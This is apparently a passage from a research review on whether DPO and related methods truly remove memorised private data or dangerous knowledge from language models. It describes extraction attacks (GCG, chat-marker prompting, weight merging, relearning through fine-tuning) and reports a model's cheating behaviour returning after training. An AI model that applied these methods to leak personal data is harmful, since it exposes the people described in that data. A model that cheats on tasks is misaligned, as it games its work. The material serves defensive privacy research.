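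The return of cheating may not mean that the behaviour had stayed in the model. Before He and colleagues taught GPT-OSS-20B to cheat, it followed the hints 26.1% of the time, so the rise from 5.9% to 11.1% after unrelated training could be a partial return to the model's original habits. The original cheating training used 2,000 examples and raised the rate to 70.3%, well above the rates after the suppressed models trained on cheating again. Unless the training schedules differed, suppression made the behaviour harder to relearn, which one wouldn't expect if it were intact and only superficially hidden.

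These tests involve someone who can change the model's weights. They don't show whether PEARL resists adversarial prompts, although practising recovery from a bad opening should help against attacks that force the model to start badly.

### Varying the number of privacy pairs

A developer could also add more privacy pairs. Yang and colleagues varied their number while keeping 1,000 helpfulness and harmlessness pairs in the pool. The last two columns give the average log-probability per token of the artificial identifiers, so lower figures mean stronger suppression:

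| Privacy pairs in the pool | Share of the pool | 270-million-parameter model | 2-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −8.0 | −7.3 |
| 269 | 21% | −9.5 | −11.8 |
| 538 | 35% | −9.7 | −12.6 |
| 1,076 | 52% | −10.6 | −31.9 |

Adding privacy pairs strengthened suppression in both models, but much more in the larger one. The largest pool only repeats the 538 pairs from the previous pool, so the fall from −12.6 to −31.9 didn't require any new identifiers. Because every run lasted 100 steps, the extra privacy pairs replaced some of the other pairs. As the privacy share rose, accuracy on the harmlessness pairs fell from 46.1% to 42.7% in the smaller model but did not decline steadily in the larger one.

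This provides almost no evidence about retained information, because the experiment did not first have the models memorise the identifiers. A test of retention would teach the model the identifiers, train it on the privacy pairs, and then try to extract the identifiers with adversarial prompts.

The low probabilities could create a new risk. If DPO suppressed only the identifiers in its pairs, rather than every string in the same format, an identifier at −31.9 would stand out to an attacker who can read the model's probabilities. This would resemble the way models reveal a secret number by avoiding it. The experiment can't show whether DPO did this, because it had no separate set of new identifiers.

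### Which predictions held

The prediction about the loss received the most support. Using the same pairs, Balanced DPO improved resistance to GCG on two of three models, and IPO outperformed DPO on Falcon. Neither result isolates the effect of the KL penalty. The poor results without a reference model suggest that some control of drift is useful. The federated-learning result concerns a different stage of training.

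The prediction about training on a wider range of prompts has less support. Falcon became resistant to fixed attacks even though its preference pairs contained no apparent attack prompts, and in the Qwen experiment a larger share of harmful prompts hardly helped DPO. SecAlign remains the strongest evidence for including attacks in the pairs, but its tests also used fixed attacks. A limited range of training prompts may still matter for stronger attacks or for private data.

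The prediction that neither change would suffice remains open. No method here stopped every attack, but the attacks that still succeeded could be explained equally well by too small a margin or by retained information. In addition, the studies that tested attack prompts after preference training measured whether models produced forbidden content, not whether they leaked memorised personal data.

Researchers could test coverage directly by training two DPO models on equal numbers of pairs, one with plain requests only and the other with several kinds of attack, then testing both on a kind of attack absent from both datasets. To test the penalty, they could train models on the same pairs at several values of beta and measure leakage on ordinary and adversarial prompts before and after training. Both experiments should use secrets that the model has already been shown to have memorised. Researchers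 could also add a DPO model to the PEARL comparison and attack all the models with prompts as well as further fine-tuning. This would help show whether training that resists relearning also resists extraction.

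## Does removing the information close the gap?

Changing the preference training did not settle whether the third explanation, retained information, is correct. Removing the information tests this more directly. If retained information is the cause, a model that never stored a patient's name, or no longer stores it, should resist attacks that succeed against DPO-trained models.

Part of this prediction is true by definition, since nobody can extract information that a model doesn't contain. The disputed questions are whether DPO leaves the information in the model, and whether methods meant to keep it out or remove it work any better.

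### What survives DPO

The most careful measurement concerns ordinary documents rather than secrets. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training with these documents included. The control was the institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the additions.

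For each document $d$ they computed

$$\tau(d)=L_{\text{new}}(d)-L_{\text{control}}(d),$$

where $L$ is the average log-probability per token under each model. The trace of training is the average difference in $\tau$ between the added document and its held-out partner. For documents that the model met only once, the trace was 0.0221, which makes each token about 2.2% more probable.

The held-out partners were essential because scientific papers that neither model had trained on still gained 0.0421 per token, apparently from the many other papers among the additions. That is nearly twice the 0.0232 that a paper gained from its own inclusion. The hospital study has no held-out comparison for the higher probabilities that its supervised model gave to real names.

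Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the institute's official post-training, with identical data and settings. The last column shows how often an added document outscored a held-out one, where chance is 50%:

| After this stage | Trace per token | Share of original trace | Added document scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.0221 | 100% | 76.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 70% | 73.1% |
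| DPO | 0.0199 | 90% | 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 89% | 69.7% |

The trace survived DPO and grew on average during that stage, but individual documents became harder to identify. The size of a pair's trace before post-training correlated only 0.34 with its size after DPO, so the average does not show the considerable change in which documents carry the trace.

This DPO run used general preference data, which did not teach the model to withhold the added documents. The trace is also far too small to imply that the model could recite them. Even with the control model for comparison, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of held-out documents detected only 3.8% of the added ones.

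The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* reports a 2024 finding that data memorised in fine-tuning often persists through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the formatting markers that precede a user's message in a chat, and recovered close matches to its supervised training examples. Models learn these markers in post-training, so prompting with them tends to produce text like the post-training data.

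Few of the outputs were near-verbatim copies. Barbero and colleagues mainly judged matches by meaning, using a second model that represents similar texts as similar lists of numbers. One matching output reproduced a maths question and its correct answer but changed the incorrect options. It scored 0.986 for similarity in meaning to the original and 0.699 for similarity in spelling. Barbero and colleagues estimate that comparing spelling alone would miss at least nine tenths of the extractable data.

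Whether the attack shows that these examples survived DPO depends on which version of the model the researchers attacked. OLMo 2's post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning. Barbero and colleagues call the model only "OLMo 2 13B", but Farhadi, Smith, Hajishirzi and the rest of the OLMo 2 team (2025) list both a base and an Instruct model of that size. The base model is an unlikely target because it hadn't learned the markers. If the researchers attacked the finished Instruct model, the examples survived DPO. If they attacked a version saved after supervised fine-tuning but before DPO, the result shows nothing about DPO's effect.

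Matching by meaning is also a poor way to measure leaks of private data. A multiple-choice maths question with different wrong answers is still useful to someone copying a training set, but a phone number with two wrong digits is useless to an identity thief. Barbero and colleagues found that examples were more likely to reappear if the model's earlier training contained similar ones, so some matches may reflect the model's familiarity with a type of question more than memory of a particular example.

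### Harmless training that brings out private data

A model that rarely reveals an email address may still have memorised it. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) further trained three finished models on 1,052 questions about facts such as a little-known person's birthday. This training data contained no email addresses. Before and after the training, they asked each model for the addresses of 200 people in the Enron emails, and separately asked it to list any Enron addresses it could.

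| Model | Requested addresses recalled | Real addresses listed freely | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% → 5.0% | 0 → 16 | 86.3% → 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% → 13.5% | 5 → 65 | 12.9% → 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% → 37.0% | 50 → 83 | 8.8% → 8.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled more than twice as many of the requested addresses but refused just as often, so a developer who monitored only refusals would have missed the change. Qwen3-8B's recall also rose, while its scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed roughly level.

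To try to rule out guessing, Zhang and Mireshghallah excluded addresses that followed obvious patterns, such as first name and surname separated by a full stop, and included 100 invented people with invented addresses. No model produced any of the invented addresses, but this does not rule out guessing, because those addresses combined a fragment of a name with a two-digit number. A model that had become better at guessing Enron's less obvious address patterns would get some real people's addresses right without producing any of the invented ones. Both before and after training, about 82% of the addresses DeepSeek-V3.1 listed freely were genuine, which is better evidence that training did not make it invent addresses more often in general.

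The reported rise may also be somewhat inflated, since the researchers compared each original model with the version that recalled most during training. Still, a rise from 31 to 74 correct addresses out of 200 is hard to explain by this selection alone.

The experiment shows that a finished model can leak little and still hold memorised data that unrelated training makes easier to extract. It can't show that DPO had hidden the addresses, because it did not compare models before and after DPO. The training had no KL penalty, and repeating it with one would show whether drift from the original model contributed, though a penalty computed on factual questions might not restrain the model's answers about email addresses.

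The case closest to privacy DPO is in *Merger-as-a-Stealer* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), which tested a Llama 2 13B model that had memorised email addresses and was then trained with DPO to withhold them. Lu, Zuo and colleagues recovered none of the addresses exactly from this model, but recovered 76% after merging its weights with those of another model. On a second dataset, they recovered only 17.5 to 20.5% after merging.

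Both further training and merging change the weights, which someone who can only send prompts can't do.

### Differential privacy and unlearning in the hospital study

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record in the first place. Suppose two datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ by one hospital letter, and let $M$ be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

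$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, adding or removing the letter hardly changes the outcome. In practice, the training software caps each record's influence on every update to the weights, then adds random noise.

Szep and colleagues fine-tuned the hospital model this way with $\varepsilon$ at 6 and $\delta$ at 0.00001. The formal guarantee at that setting is loose. Since $e^6$ is about 403, including one letter in the training data could raise the probability of an outcome from 0.1% to about 40%. The noise may protect the letters better than the guarantee requires, but testing is the only way to find out.

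The guarantee also applies to individual records, not names. A doctor's name may appear in hundreds of letters, and the model can learn it from the letters together even if no single one has much influence. As Szep and colleagues put it, differential privacy protects the people who contribute data but takes no account of whom the data describe.

Unlearning starts after the model has trained on the private data. UnDial, the method in the hospital study, takes the model's own predictions, lowers the score of the token to forget, and trains the model to match the adjusted predictions. This is less likely to damage the model's other abilities than penalising it for producing the token.

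These are the results for seed 42 of the 1B model. The sampling columns count correct names across 32 random outputs per prefix, and the last column measures how closely the model's follow-up plans resemble the real ones:

| Training | Cross-match count | Cross-match count, first letter given | Correct names, sampling | Correct names, sampling, first letter given | Plan score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
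| Base | 1,940 | 9,638 | 82 | 815 | 0.523 |
| Supervised | 1,604 | 11,754 | 71 | 849 | 0.715 |
| Differential privacy | 161 | 5,624 | 91 | 1,109 | 0.699 |
| UnDial | 1,587 | 9,456 | 43 | 752 | 0.673 |
| DPO | 1,163 | 6,298 | 42 | 733 | 0.708 |
| Differential privacy, then DPO | 155 | 6,108 | 107 | 1,098 | 0.682 |

Differential privacy cut the cross-match count from 1,604 to 161, while DPO cut it only to 1,163. Under repeated sampling, DPO did better, producing 42 correct names against 91 for differential privacy. Using both methods together did not combine their benefits. The combined model kept the low cross-match count but produced 107 correct names under sampling, the most of any model without the first letter. Its follow-up plans were also worse than those from either method alone.

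In the sampling test, the base model guessed 82 names correctly, and a model that had stored nothing from the letters should guess about as many. The differentially private model got 91. The DPO model got 42, well below the base model, so it was probably avoiding names. If so, the differentially private model's higher count is compatible with better removal. But the supervised model, which trained on the letters without protection, got only 71, so this test gives no sign that there was much memory to remove.

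The cross-match result is harder to interpret. The differentially private model produced 161 cross-matches, far fewer than the base model's 1,940, and absence of memory can't explain the difference. Szep and colleagues observed that differentially private models sometimes repeated themselves under the true-prefix attack, which could account for part of it.

The advantage also varies between runs. Across the same three seeds, the differentially private models averaged 327 cross-matches, compared with 1,414 for the supervised models and 1,185 for the DPO models. With seed 24, however, the differentially private model had the most cross-matches, at 450, compared with 376 for the supervised model and 346 for the DPO model.

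For larger models, DPO produced fewer cross-matches than differential privacy, with 532 against 1,043 at 3B and 18 against more than 1,000 at 8B. The differentially private models were close to the base models. The 3B base model produced 945 cross-matches, and at 8B the base and differentially private models each produced 13 exact matches. This similarity is roughly what one would expect if differential privacy kept the letters' names out of the weights but left the model's ordinary guesses unchanged.

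Szep and colleagues applied UnDial to one set of names and tested extraction on another, so their results can't show whether unlearning removes a name. Any improvement had to come from a general change in how the model handles names. A direct test would be to try to extract the names UnDial targeted.

The comparison of reworded attacks covers only the base, supervised and DPO models, not these alternatives. Running the same attacks on the alternatives would test whether they remove the information. If DPO only makes the model avoid names, a reworded prompt could still elicit them, whereas a model that no longer stored the names could only guess. The test would also need names from outside the training letters for comparison.

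### How long unlearning lasts

Audits of unlearning have mostly tested whether retraining a model can restore what it lost. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarises this earlier work as showing that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer, consistently undid existing safeguards, citing studies including Łucki and colleagues (2024) and Deeb and Roger (2024).

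Fast recovery suggests that a method suppressed information without erasing it, but that depends on the retraining data. If the data contain the erased fact, the model may simply learn it again. This is why the result was ambiguous when an edited secret returned after one training step in Rupa and Andy's toy model. An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by retraining on some of the erased facts and testing the others. If the others return too, the model probably still held them.

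This kind of audit is also a harsher test than an attack by prompt. If a hospital only lets outsiders send questions to its model, they can't retrain it, so an unlearning method that fails after a hundred training steps might still be good enough, provided that no prompt has the same effect. A developer who publishes the weights can't rule out retraining.

### Filtering the training data

The surest way to keep information out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a language model to compile a list of technical terms from about 24,000 relevant documents, then removed any training document containing at least two of the terms. In a milder version, they ran the flagged documents from the last part of training through a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless.

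The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. The strict filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main training data. The models trained on filtered data scored low on questions about the target topics, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models then resisted relearning the missing material for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as long as models protected by post-training. The post-training methods tested scramble a model's internal activations on harmful text, and one also trains the model against deliberate disturbances to those activations. DPO was not among them, so the experiment doesn't measure how much better filtering is than DPO.

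The result does support the prediction about retained information. When a model had never learned the information, an attacker had to supply a great deal of it, whereas safeguards added after a model had learned it failed much sooner. This result concerns fine-tuning, but a prompt can teach a model even less about a subject it never learned, unless the prompt contains the relevant facts.

The filtered models could use those facts when they appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. The activation-scrambling methods helped prevent this, so they complement filtering. No combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and information in the prompt.

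Filtering by topic works because dangerous biology tends to occur in documents with recognisable vocabulary. Personal names occur in all kinds of documents, so dropping every document that contains one would leave little to train on. Masking the names instead is more practical, and the hospital could do this in the input letters as well as the plans before fine-tuning.

Masking protects only the names that somebody finds. Misspelled and unusual names are easy to miss, and a model could memorise them. Differential privacy limits the influence of every letter on the model, so nobody has to identify the names first. A hospital could use both, masking the names it can find and relying on differential privacy for the rest. Neither would stop the model from guessing a common surname.

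### Distillation after unlearning

Training from scratch on filtered data is expensive, and it doesn't help a developer who discovers the problem after training. Distillation, which trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), may be a compromise. A developer could first use unlearning to stop the teacher from disclosing the information, then train a student on the teacher's outputs. Information that remains in the teacher's weights but never affects its outputs cannot reach the student.

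A student model trained to imitate a clean teacher has to start without the information. Rupa and Andy's nine-secret model kept a trace of its secrets even after it learned to imitate such a teacher. A student with freshly initialised weights wouldn't have this trace, but it would need much more training.

The teacher's outputs also have to be clean. Barbero and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with a model trained on the original supervised data. Their model scored about as well on most of eight benchmarks but did much worse at following instructions (0.50 against 0.66). Much of the original dataset's value had therefore passed through generated text. If a teacher occasionally writes a patient's name, the student could learn it in the same way.

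That experiment involved no unlearning and did not test for private data, so it shows a risk of distillation but not how well distillation would work after unlearning. To find out, a researcher could plant known secrets in a teacher, apply unlearning, and distil the teacher into a newly initialised student. The researcher would then test the teacher, the student and a DPO model with the same adversarial prompts and the same attempts at retraining. If secrets could be recovered from the teacher but not the student, that would be good evidence that distillation had not transferred them.

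### Secrets that the model needs

None of these methods can protect a secret that the model must have in its context to do its task. A developer can remove a password from the training data and make the model unlearn it, but the password will be back in the model's context whenever the system prompt includes it.

Some secrets don't need to be in the context. If a user must supply a password before seeing a document, ordinary software can check the password and give the model the document only when it is correct. The model then has nothing to reveal to users without the password. This removes the information at the level of the whole system, and it works against any prompt as long as the software is secure.

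Other tasks can't be done without the private information. An assistant that writes to a patient needs the patient's name and diagnosis, and an agent preparing an expense report may need the user's bank statement. The developer can limit which files the model receives and who can send it instructions, but only the model's behaviour protects whatever remains in the context.
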